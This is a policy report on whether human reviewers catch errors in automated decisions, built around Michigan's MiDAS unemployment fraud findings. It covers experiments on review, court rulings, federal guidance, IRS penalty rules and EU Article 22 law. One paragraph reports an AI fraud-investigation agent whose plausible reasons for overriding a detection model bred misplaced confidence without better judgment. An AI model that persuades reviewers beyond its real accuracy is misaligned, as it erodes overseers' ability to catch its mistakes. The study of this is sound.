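De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied how experienced staff dealt with wrong risk scores at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, a program gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the screen displayed a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation. Some scores were wrong because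 a fault made the program read families' past records as zero.

The workers did not rely on the displayed score alone. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, because social workers who then visited the families opened a case in more than half of the reports that had been scored too low, compared with 15% of the others.

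The workers were much less successful at correcting for scores that were too high than for scores that were too low. Below the top of the scale, they investigated overscored families about as often as correctly scored ones. At the top, they investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label and 57% of those that should not have had it. Some of the 57% may have deserved a visit for other reasons, since the score was only one of the things the workers had to consider.

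Because this was not an experiment, reports with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not see. Reviewers also sometimes correct harsh mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which Maryland judges tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly too high but follow ones that were too low for violent offenses.

Still, the hotline is among the best evidence that human review can work, and it is more encouraging than Green's conclusion that people mostly cannot do what oversight policies require. The hotline workers had information apart from the score, because they had heard the call and could look up the family's actual records. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. By contrast, a Michigan examiner reviewing a default finding often had only a mismatch and an unanswered form.

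### Mistakes of reasoning

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested which kinds of mistake reviewers notice. They recruited 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, including the deliberate errors.

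Participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the figures that were in the table but did not count under the rules of the task, fewer than the half they would have caught by tossing a coin.

A default finding of fraud usually contains the last kind of mistake, because the facts in the file are accurate and the reviewer has to notice that none of them bears on intent. In the earlier hypothetical system, 900 of 1,000 fraud findings were wrong. Reviewers who caught 82% of them would leave 162 people wrongly accused, while those who caught 31% would leave 621. Trained examiners should do better than online volunteers, but the gap between the two kinds of mistake is a reason not to judge reviewers by how well they spot typing errors.

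Giving some participants the chance to win a bonus for accuracy had no effect. People who were skeptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, mainly because they let fewer errors through.

### Checking default judgments with a language model

A court's review of default judgments is the closest parallel to reviewing default fraud findings. In Los Angeles, defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff usually have to check the creditor's papers without hearing from the defendant. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) estimates that staff spend an average of four minutes on each case, with more than a dozen legal requirements to verify.

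The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy old debts. Of these, 4% had a defect that should have prevented judgment altogether, such as a debt too old to sue over. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first. In one sample of 92 requests, the court had refused none on the grounds the researchers examined, although a human reviewer had seen the files and six had a defect serious enough for refusal.

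The team then built an assistant with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. For each requirement, the assistant recommended an answer and quoted supporting passages from the file. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Half the students, chosen at random, had the assistant.

| Measure | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
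|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on a requirement | about 88% | about 94% |
| Cases the student should have rejected, and did | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Inflated claims the student caught | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

The students with the assistant also took 26% less time on each requirement. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some on requirements that students working alone judged correctly. The assistant alone was about 93% accurate, so on average the students added very little to its accuracy. A defender of automatic decisions could fairly cite that result, but the counts of defective cases are small, and the first difference in those counts is due to a single case.

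The students working without help were far stricter than the court had been. They had a checklist and more time, and they knew they were taking part in a study. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. The law students who helped the researchers establish the correct answers spent 14 minutes on a case, more than three times as long as the court's staff.

The requirements in these cases concern documents rather than what a debtor knew. But a similar tool could search a fraud file for a passage showing that the claimant knew her statement was false, and quote it. In a typical Michigan default, there would be nothing to quote, and the examiner would see that before signing.

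Quotations help because a reviewer can check them. An explanation in the model's own words may instead mislead the reviewer. Worledge and colleagues cite experiments in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong answers. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a related danger in an AI agent that investigated possible frauds and could depart from a detection model's result. The agent's coherent reasons for doing so encouraged misplaced confidence without improving its judgment.

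There is less evidence from the people who handle benefits and fraud. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a randomized trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbot was accurate. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, an article with the same title as the emissions experiment, argues that fraud examiners under pressure are likely to rely on risk scores and look for familiar patterns. He recommends pilots and audits of how examiners use these tools but does not report an experiment. There seem to be no controlled experiments in which benefit-fraud examiners decide whether a claimant lied.

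### What makes review more effective

Most proposals for better review rest on the same few conditions, and researchers have tested some of them much more directly than others.

| Condition | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Reviewers see the evidence before the score | Experiments in radiology and other fields |
| Enough time for each case | Some support from other fields |
| No manager's approval needed to disagree | Experiments on extra work, but not on approval |
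| Feedback on past decisions | Experiments on students and volunteers |
| Seeded test cases | Researchers use them to measure review, but their value as a routine check is only recommended |

The case for showing evidence first is based partly on research in radiology. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions, background information about the patient, or both. The background information improved their performance, but the predictions made no difference on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. A fraud examiner could make the second mistake by treating a wage mismatch and a risk score based on it as separate reasons for suspicion.

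In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who checked statements for accuracy relied too much on an AI assistant when they saw its full verdict, and help that pointed less directly to an answer misled them less. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that an AI model's suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right, with no significant change on questions it had got wrong. Giving people parts of the problem without the model's answers carried less risk of over-reliance, but when the model was right, this method left them 25 points less accurate than the suggestions did.

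Whether an agency should withhold the machine's answer therefore depends on how often that answer is right. An agency with a system like Michigan's, where most findings were wrong, should withhold it. As a compromise, examiners could write down their own conclusion before looking at the score. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this order by comparing radiologists who recorded a provisional judgment before seeing an AI system's output with radiologists who saw the output from the start.

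Earlier research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that time pressure can make people rely more on automated advice, but newer experiments are less clear about whether more time helps. In the emissions study, time and accuracy had almost no simple correlation, though slower participants were more accurate after the researchers allowed for other differences between people. Slower participants also rejected more correct figures. People may not use the time they have, either. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that participants made less effort when the AI was confident. All of a logic tree's findings appear confident, because it returns only "fraud" or "not fraud" with no indication of uncertainty.

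Under CSG's advice to Michigan, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval whenever she disagreed with the software. The closest experimental test is again the emissions study, in which half the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. In fraud cases, these two kinds of mistake are not equally serious, and a rule that discourages examiners from overturning findings will keep wrong findings in place as well as correct ones.

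Needing a supervisor's approval is a bigger obstacle than typing in a number, because it also exposes the employee to criticism. It does not prevent all disagreement, since the Allegheny workers got approval in about a third of the reports with a mandatory label. The requirement's effect there is unknown because nobody varied it.

Making disagreement part of the job may work better than just permitting it. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment in lending in which "structured disagreement" with an algorithm reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. The improvement came from cases where the human and the algorithm disagreed, not from a general loosening of standards.

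Feedback is harder to provide in fraud work than in a laboratory. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned feedback among 420 psychology students before an assistant argued against the answer each of them was surest of. A researcher can tell a student which answer was right, but an examiner may never find out whether a claimant lied, and hears nothing if the claimant does not appeal. Encountering errors alone does not seem to substitute for feedback. In the emissions study, whether participants first saw three wrong suggestions or three correct ones made no difference to how they handled the rest. Warnings may make people more alert. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had received a warning reported noticing errors in the AI's results, compared with 82% of those who had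 not.

Seeded test cases, invented files mixed into an examiner's ordinary work, would supply the missing feedback. They would also measure the share of wrong findings that reviewers correct, which Michigan's figures could not. If an office's examiners overturned 30 of 40 false findings, the agency could be fairly confident that their true correction rate was between 60% and 86%. At half an hour per file, the test would take 20 hours of staff time.

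To test its examiners, the agency would first have to decide the right answer for each file. If Michigan had used its own logic trees to set the answers, an examiner who found fraud in a file that showed only a missed deadline would have been marked correct. Someone who did not write the rules, such as an appeal judge or an outside auditor, would therefore have to mark the test.

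## Whether notice and appeal undo wrong findings

A claimant who thinks a fraud finding is wrong can usually appeal, and the case for automatic decisions depends on people doing so. In Michigan, a claimant could ask the agency to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative law judge, an appeals commission and finally the state courts. Few claimants even asked the agency to reconsider.

### Who appealed in Michigan

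MiDAS had a part in 67,740 fraud findings, according to state figures that Judge Alice Batchelder cites in her dissent in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2023), a federal appeals court ruling. The agency later counted 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed, so claimants had appealed just under 5,000, or about 7%.

The agency eventually reversed 43,928 of the findings that nobody had appealed. Even if all the appealed findings were wrong and every appeal succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about one wrong finding in ten. ("Wrong" here means that the agency could not support the finding.)

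People who objected had a very high success rate. In the disputed cases that the agency took back from the appeal system in 2015, its staff confirmed fraud in only 8% of those they re-examined first. (That batch was larger than the number of appealed findings, so the agency must have counted cases differently in the two exercises.) In the later review, the agency also reversed 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. This means that 92% is too high an error rate for the whole system, and that a failure to appeal can't be treated as acceptance of the finding. The people who objected seem to have had stronger cases, but most of the others had good cases too.

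Agencies rarely re-examine findings that nobody contests, so outsiders often have only the results of appeals. These can make the same program look reliable or unreliable, depending on how unappealed decisions are counted. The 3.3% error rate that the Supreme Court accepted in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the disability benefits case, counted every unappealed decision as correct. Among one group of appealed decisions in the same program, the reversal rate was 58.6%, but that rate doesn't show how many unappealed decisions were wrong.

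### The Mathews test applied to a fraud notice

The US Constitution forbids a state to take someone's property without due process of law. Courts use the *Mathews* test to decide how much process a state owes. The test weighs the person's stake, the risk of error, and the value and cost of extra safeguards. The Michigan Court of Appeals applied it to a finding from the MiDAS period in *Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity/Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023).

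On May 9, 2014, the agency issued six documents to Lillian Scott under four case numbers. One stated that she had quit her job for "other personal reasons". Another stated that her actions indicated she had "intentionally misled and/or concealed information", but did not identify the information. Scott protested in 2018, after the agency had started taking her tax refunds and part of her wages.

Scott faced a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, plus interest. Michigan's maximum penalty for tax fraud was far lower, at 100%. In an example from Batchelder's dissent, a claimant who received $400 owes $3,232 four years later, made up of the $400, a $1,600 penalty and $1,232 in interest.

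The Michigan Court of Appeals cited an error rate of 93% from an earlier ruling in the Cahoo case, made at a stage when the federal judges had to assume that the claimants' allegations were true. The claimants had attributed the figure to a report by the state's Auditor General. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, their lawyer later conceded that the state had never produced such a report and that the claimants had relied on news articles. The agency's own final review put the error rate for automatic findings at 85%, so the risk of error was high on either figure.

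Making the accusation specific helps only claimants who receive and read the letter. Requiring the agency to find evidence of intent before it accuses anyone also helps claimants who never receive the letter.

The Michigan Court of Appeals held that the burden of explaining the accusation was minimal because the agency already had the facts and had put them in another notice. The District Court had taken a similar view of the questionnaires, which the state could have improved by editing a template.

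Having someone weigh the evidence in every case would cost more. Suppose that this takes $100 of staff time per case, or $100,000 for 1,000 default findings, and that each finding carries a $1,600 penalty. The work would pay for itself if staff prevented at least 63 wrong findings, which is possible if 700 of the 1,000 are wrong but not if only 30 are. Courts do not calculate this so exactly, and a false accusation does more than financial harm. But under *Mathews*, too, the argument for an extra safeguard is stronger when an agency's findings are often wrong.

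The court called the fraud notice "plainly deficient". The agency argued that Scott could have found the missing facts in the other documents. Two of the three judges disagreed, because the notice about quitting had a different case number and did not accuse her of lying about why she left. They accepted that this notice adequately explained why she was disqualified from benefits, but the agency had not properly explained why it thought she was dishonest.

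Scott wanted the court to cancel the fraud finding. Instead, the court gave her 30 days to seek a review, nine years after the agency made the finding. The ruling is unpublished, so other Michigan courts do not have to follow it.

### Hearings before payments stop, and letters that come back

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before welfare payments end, because an eligible person might otherwise have nothing to live on while appealing. The Court also entitled recipients to know the reasons and to confront the witnesses against them.

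The Court did not extend this right to disability benefits in *Mathews*. It thought recipients were less likely to be destitute, and that their cases depended mainly on medical reports and less on whether someone was telling the truth. Whether a claimant lied is a question of credibility, so in that respect a fraud case is closer to *Goldberg*. But agencies often make fraud findings about benefits that have already ended, so there are no payments to stop and it is harder to say when the claimant loses something.

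A right to a hearing is of little use to someone who doesn't know about it. In *Jones v. Flowers* (2006), a state sent certified letters to a man about selling his house for unpaid taxes, and the post office returned them. The Supreme Court held that a government that learns its notice has failed must take further reasonable steps if it can, such as resending the letter by ordinary mail, but does not have to search for a new address.

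Batchelder writes that thousands of Michigan's letters were returned and the agency did not follow up. *Jones* is less useful to people whose notices went to an online account, because an unread message is not returned to the sender. But the agency could have checked for unread messages, since its records showed when someone had opened an account.

### Two appeals in the Cahoo case

The federal appeals court for Michigan ruled twice on whether the claimants could sue agency officials. The officials relied on qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right so clearly established that any reasonable official would have known about it. Judge Clay wrote the first opinion, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), and Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote the second.

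| | January 2019 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the case | The court assumed that the allegations were true | The claimants had to support them with evidence |
| What the claimants lost | Their right to benefits at once, and later tax refunds | Money that the agency collected months or years after the finding |
| Chance to object first | No adequate notice or hearing | A questionnaire, notices and at least 30 days to object |
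| Result | The officials had no immunity from the due process claim | The two remaining officials had immunity |

In 2019, the officials argued that claimants could have appealed. Clay answered that an appeal after the loss is not enough when the loss results from an agency's established procedure, since the agency could have offered a hearing beforehand. He considered the right to a prior hearing clearly established, even though the agency had used new technology. Otherwise, he wrote, officials could escape liability by automating plainly unconstitutional conduct.

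By 2023 only four claimants remained, and the District Court had refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. None of the four had been receiving benefits when the agency found fraud. Sutton therefore treated the case as one about collecting old payments, and found no precedent that would have warned the officials that their forms and appeal procedure were inadequate for that purpose. He stood by the 2019 ruling for cases in which a state cuts off current benefits without a hearing.

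The second ruling did not approve MiDAS. Sutton wrote that the court did not need to decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. He also thought it made no sense to let a computer program make findings that require judging intent, or to spread earnings evenly over a period. Claims against two contractors were still pending.

The judges disagreed mainly about when the claimants had lost something. Sutton thought the loss occurred when the agency took money or refused new benefits, so claimants had the right to appeal before it happened. Batchelder thought it occurred when the agency issued the finding, because the notices disqualified the claimant and demanded repayment and a penalty. In her view, only the questionnaire came before the loss, and a jury could have found that questionnaire inadequate.

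According to Sutton, the finding was an internal "red flag" during the 30 days for appeal. That understates its effect, because the finding became final unless the claimant objected. A claimant who objected in time could stop it before the agency took any money, but none of the four did.

They also disagreed about the opportunity to reply. Sutton pointed out that the questionnaire invited claimants to add a statement and evidence. According to Batchelder, the software ignored any statement unless the claimant had chosen "Other" from eight answers. Someone who ticked the box saying that another person had filed her claim would receive a fraud finding, whatever she wrote underneath.

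Officials can still lose immunity when a precedent fits the case more closely. In August 2026 the same court refused immunity to a Cincinnati city manager in a dispute over a public employee's dismissal, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Washington v. City of Cincinnati, OH* (2026). In 1985 the Supreme Court had recognized a right to a hearing before such dismissals.

### The missing first decision

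Some Michigan claimants had a stronger argument under state law than under the Constitution. Under the unemployment statute, the agency first issues a "determination". If a claimant protests, the agency must review its decision. If it issues a "redetermination", she can appeal to an administrative law judge. In some fraud cases, the agency had begun with a redetermination, skipping the determination that the claimant could have protested.

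The Michigan Supreme Court's *Department of Licensing and Regulatory Affairs/Unemployment Insurance Agency v Lucente* (2021) concerns two men who continued to claim benefits after finding full-time jobs. The agency demanded $4,794 from Frank Lucente plus $18,276 in penalties, and $1,810 from Michael Herzog plus $7,240 in penalties. Herzog said he had misunderstood how many weeks of benefits he could receive, and he offered to repay them without the penalty.

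The agency admitted using the wrong kind of decision but argued that the error was harmless, because both men knew the accusation and could have a full hearing before a judge. The Michigan Supreme Court replied that, on that reasoning, the agency could skip the first step in every case, and the right to protest would mean nothing. The court accepted that the agency's argument might have been a good one if the question had been what the Constitution requires, but the statute required an original determination of fraud. Paying benefits did not count as one, because eligibility is separate from whether a claimant had a "culpable mental state".

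Two justices thought the agency had merely mislabeled its decisions. Their view has some merit, since neither claimant seems to have been confused about what the agency suspected. Both had told the agency they were unemployed when they were working full-time, so the court may have set aside correct findings.

The ruling nevertheless helped people who could not have won on other grounds. Two of the decisions against Scott were redeterminations, and the Michigan Court of Appeals held them invalid even though she had waited almost four years to protest. In the same court's *Sharon Austin v. Hospice North Ottawa Community* (2022), another claimant had her fraud findings and penalties overturned for the same reason.

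The benefit to future claimants is smaller. An agency can comply by sending an original determination and then confirming it, and a claimant who never opens the first letter will not use her right to protest it.

### What a usable challenge needs

A person can use an appeal only if several other conditions are met. The table compares what Michigan offered under MiDAS with later changes. Most of the changes come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), which announced the settlement of an earlier lawsuit.

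| What the claimant needs | Under MiDAS | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| The specific accusation | The fraud notice stated only a conclusion | The agency promised clearer forms |
| The data behind it | Claimants reached hearings without the agency's information, according to Batchelder | The agency agreed to obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks |
| A way to appeal late | One year from the date of mailing, with good cause | Three years for fraud findings, from July 2018 |
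| A pause in collection | Collection could begin once the 30 days had passed | The agency agreed to keep delaying collection during an appeal |
| Help | Staff did not answer more than 90% of calls to the number on the notices | The agency made a general promise of better customer service |

The time limit matters most to people who learn of a finding only when the agency tries to collect. Khadija Cole, one of the four claimants in the 2023 ruling, first heard of hers from a statement of debt about 18 months later. Kristen Mendyk said she discovered hers when she applied for benefits again after three years. A one-year limit would have excluded both. The current three-year limit in the Michigan Legislature's *MCL 421.32a* would give Cole time to act, but Mendyk might still be too late because it runs from the date of mailing. If the period began when the claimant learned of the finding, both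 could appeal, though the agency would face more disputes about what people knew and when.

The claimant also needs a good reason for the delay. Michigan's rule, as quoted by the Michigan Court of Appeals (2020), counts failure to receive "a reasonable and timely notice" as a good reason. How judges apply the rule can depend on how well someone argues the case. Maggie Barnowski received two notices that named different former employers, and by the time she learned which one mattered, it was too late to appeal. The state appeals court first ruled against her, then reversed itself, crediting her brief with giving it "a more accurate understanding of the facts", according to WHMI's *Howell Woman Wins After Appeals Court Admits Error*. Most people disputing a few thousand dollars could not produce a brief that persuades an appeals court to reverse itself.

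A pause in collection that applies only during an appeal has a similar limit. It protects the roughly 7% who objected but not those who never saw the notice. An agency could protect more people by waiting to take a tax refund until it has reached the claimant, for instance by telephone. That would delay collection from people who avoid its calls, but interest already compensates the agency for the delay.

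### Refunds and damages

Lawsuits and political pressure did more than individual appeals to undo Michigan's findings. Several claimants and the Sugar Law Center, a legal organization in Detroit, filed *Zynda v. Arwood* in April 2015, four months before the agency turned off automatic fraud decisions. The 2017 settlement bound the agency to several practices it had already adopted, including sending fraud determinations by mail as well as email.

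When the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced the settlement, its staff were already reviewing about 50,000 cases involving some 40,000 people. The review later grew, and by August 2017 the agency had completed it and reversed almost nine times as many findings as claimants had ever appealed. Claimants did not have to prove anything, or even know that a finding existed, for the agency to reverse it.

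The agency said it would refund $20.8 million, an average of about $470 for each reversed finding, although it had not collected anything from many of the people it cleared. A refund also covers only what the agency took. Three of the four claimants in the 2023 ruling had filed for bankruptcy, and getting back a tax refund would not undo that.

To recover more, claimants had to sue for damages. Sutton's ruling meant they could not recover damages from the two officials, but a separate class action in state court, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, was against the agency itself. In July 2022 a divided Michigan Supreme Court let the claimants seek damages in the case, which could cover up to 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek damages* (2022). That October, the state agreed to settle for $20 million,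 seven years after the case began.

The refunds and the settlement together come to about $41 million. According to Batchelder, the agency's operating fund grew by $152 million while MiDAS was making automatic fraud findings. Some of that growth may have come from correct findings or from sources other than fraud penalties.

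## When the law requires a person to decide

Michigan's claimants had to appeal, sue or wait for a mass review because nobody had properly judged their cases at the start. Several laws now require a person to take part in such decisions. Depending on the law, the requirement can apply when someone is accused, when the accused objects or when software is used. The laws also differ in what the person must do, from examining the facts to writing a line of approval.

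### The Labor Department's dispute with Michigan

On September 4, 2015, a U.S. Department of Labor administrator emailed the director of Michigan's unemployment agency to warn that a fraud determination "may not be made by an automated system". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the email among the evidence. On October 1, the department gave every state the same instruction in its *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015).

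The department based this rule on a general condition of federal grants. States receive money to run unemployment insurance only if their methods are "reasonably calculated to insure full payment" of benefits when due. The department interprets this condition as requiring a complete investigation before any determination, and it reserves judgments of credibility and intent for staff.

Michigan replied that the federal manuals contained no such limit. The wording gives that reply some support, since the grant condition doesn't mention software and the October letter cites no earlier text that expressly banned automated fraud findings. But the duty to investigate applied whether a person or a program made the decision, and finding fraud because a deadline had passed involved no investigation.

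*Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention*, a 2017 supplement from the U.S. Department of Labor, answers states' questions about the letter. In it, the department says that states can never fully automate a fraud determination. Software can determine that a claimant was overpaid without fraud, but only if the agency gave her adequate notice and tried to get the facts from her, she did not respond, and the employer or someone else supplied enough information to establish the overpayment for a particular week.

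The supplement also limits what a state can conclude when a claimant ignores a request for information. The state can stop her payments until she responds, but her silence is not enough to show that it wrongly paid her in earlier weeks. The state needs a separate determination based on facts to establish that.

The department also answered that a state with only a quarterly total of a claimant's earnings cannot establish an overpayment for any week. If that total were all the state had for Nora Beck, the hypothetical claimant who earned $5,200 in the first five weeks of a quarter, it would have no overpayment to call fraud.

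Beck would be less safe if her employer reported wages by pay period. The state can spread wages evenly over a pay period of up to a month if it has tried again to get weekly figures and failed. If her second pay period covered weeks five to eight, and she earned $1,040 in week five and nothing afterwards, the state would assign $260 to each week. She would then appear to have hidden $780 over her first three weeks on benefit. The state would have to tell her about the calculation and let her rebut it, so she would still depend on receiving the letter.

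The U.S. Department of Labor expects states to record their attempts to reach a claimant and to use email or telephone if they have those details. It adds that states may need to do more to confirm an address when the benefit year has ended, as Patti Jo Cahoo's had. In August 2026 the department still listed the 2015 letter as active, with no expiry date.

The guidance protects against default findings mainly through its rules about evidence. It doesn't specify how long an examiner should spend on a case or forbid the use of a logic tree. An agency that followed only the instruction to use staff could therefore have kept Michigan's old rule and had employees apply it.

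### Michigan's ban

Michigan added a similar requirement to its own law in an act that took effect in April 2017. The act (Michigan Legislature, 2016) prohibited fraud determinations "based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy" in information from a claimant or employer. It also required an employee or agent to "examine the facts and independently determine" that the violation was willful or intentional before the agency makes a determination. Both requirements remain in the version of the *Michigan Employment Security Act* (Michigan Legislature, 1936) that took effect on July 17, 2026.

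The ban on relying solely on a discrepancy is narrower than it looks. In a typical default case, the agency had a discrepancy and an unanswered questionnaire, so it could argue that it had relied on both. If a former employer had disputed the claim, the agency could also argue that a person, not a computer, had identified the discrepancy.

The duty to determine intent independently closes most of this gap, because an examiner who must record fraud whenever a claimant misses a deadline has not determined anything independently. This duty is also more specific than the federal requirement that staff make the determination, because it requires the employee to determine intent, which MiDAS could not assess.

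The statute does not require the employee to record which facts she examined or why she inferred intent, so a claimant who suspects that she merely approved the computer's result may find this hard to prove. The law also did not immediately remove the faulty forms. Almost three years after it took effect, a claimant who ticked "I needed the money" could still be accused of fraud.

The examiner's conclusion about intent affects whether and how quickly the agency can recover an overpayment. Someone who received too much money by mistake can ask the agency to waive repayment because she is poor, and the agency can take no more than half of each later benefit payment or paycheck. The statute removes both protections if the overpayment resulted from an intentional false statement.

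### A computer-proposed tax penalty

The IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024), in force since December 23, 2024, define the exemption that lets the agency impose automatically calculated penalties without a supervisor's approval. A penalty counts as automatic if an IRS program generates the notice proposing it. It loses that status only if the taxpayer challenges the penalty or the underlying tax and an IRS employee considers the challenge before the agency imposes the penalty or sends a notice of deficiency that includes it. A notice of deficiency is the formal demand that a taxpayer can dispute in the Tax Court.

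In the regulation's sixth example, a taxpayer's reply does not change how her penalty is treated. A program finds that her return omits income reported by someone else, and sends a notice proposing more tax and a penalty for substantially understating it. Suppose the extra tax is $7,000 and the penalty, at 20%, is $1,400. She has 30 days to reply. She writes only to ask for more time, receives it and does not write again. The program then issues a notice of deficiency. Because she never disputed the tax or the penalty, the $1,400 penalty still counts as automatic and no supervisor has to approve it.

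| The taxpayer's response | What happens next | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|
| None | The program issues the notice of deficiency | No |
| Asks for more time, then nothing | The program issues the notice of deficiency | No |
| Disputes the income | Nobody considers her reply before the notice goes out | No |
| Disputes the income | An employee considers her reply and keeps the penalty | Yes |

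One commenter on the draft regulation was worried about the third row because the IRS could avoid the need for approval by ignoring a taxpayer's letter. The Treasury Department answered that IRS policy already requires "full and fair consideration" of evidence against a penalty. It added that if nobody had read the letter, no individual would have made the initial determination, so there would be no supervisor to approve it.

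That reading is reasonable for a law meant to stop tax officials from threatening penalties to gain leverage in negotiations, since a penalty that a program applies automatically isn't used that way. It is much less reassuring as protection against mistakes, because taxpayers lose the right to a supervisor's approval in exactly the cases that nobody has considered.

When a supervisor is involved, she can approve a penalty with any writing that shows her assent, without a signature or particular words. The Treasury rejected a proposal for digital signatures with automatic timestamps, citing a court decision that accepted a stamp. In another of its examples, the supervisor approves a penalty after the taxpayer has agreed to pay it. The exemption and the sixth example were unchanged in August 2026 in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supervisory and higher level official approval for penalties*.

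None of the regulation's examples involves fraud. The penalty in the sixth example depends mainly on the size of the shortfall, which a program can calculate. The same exemption can also cover negligence penalties, which require a judgment about someone's conduct. To address those cases, the National Taxpayer Advocate has proposed that employees decide every negligence penalty.

### Europe's ban and its exceptions

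Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. A fraud finding with a penalty would have such effects. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with listed exceptions.

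An organization can automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorizes it. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automation must contain suitable safeguards, but the GDPR does not specify human review as one of them.

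This last exception matters most for public agencies. The GDPR's introductory text lists monitoring and preventing fraud and tax evasion among the purposes for which a law might authorize automated decisions. The Dutch law that supplements the GDPR lets public bodies automate some decisions needed for their tasks if the decisions do not involve profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behavior. A rule that checks whether a letter arrived by a deadline is arguably not profiling. Such a law could therefore allow Michigan's cruder method more readily than a sophisticated risk score.

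In 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticized the proposal for abandoning the article's structure as a ban with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft dated February 20, seems to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The existing ban applies unless the EU adopts an amendment.

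### Scores that settle the result

An agency could try to avoid Article 22 by having one organization calculate a score and another act on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited this approach in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision.

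The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Otherwise the law would leave a gap in the applicant's protection. SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The ruling does not set a percentage for heavy reliance. Suppose a private company scores benefit claims for an agency, and examiners find fraud in 98 of every 100 cases with a high score. The score then probably settles the result. If the examiners investigate the same cases and find fraud in 35, the score looks more like a flag for investigation. But the rate of agreement is not conclusive either way, since examiners could agree with an accurate score after carefully checking each file. A court would also need to know what the examiners did with each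 file.

In February 2025 the same court considered what a person can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a court or regulator, which would weigh the competing interests.

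An explanation of that kind would quickly expose a default finding. Michigan would have had to tell a claimant that it would not have found fraud on that basis if she had returned the form four days earlier. She or a judge could then see that the date of her reply had nothing to do with whether she had lied. But this right covers decisions that fall under Article 22, so an agency could still resist giving an explanation by claiming that a person had made the decision. The claimant also has to know about the finding and ask for the explanation.

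### Drivers accused of fraud

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered such a claim in April 2023. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal, accusing them of fraud. The company argued that Article 22 did not apply because its employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted that argument in 2021.

The appeal court held that Uber had failed to show that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. This is the most useful of the European rulings for default findings, because it concerns an accusation of fraud and requires the organization to prove that its reviewers had a real influence on the decisions. European data protection authorities had already issued similar guidelines, which require a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

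Michelle Davison's case in Michigan would be a good test of the Amsterdam approach, because employees handled the file but had to follow the logic trees. Under the European guidelines, any number of people handling a file would not count as human involvement if they lacked the authority to reach a different result.

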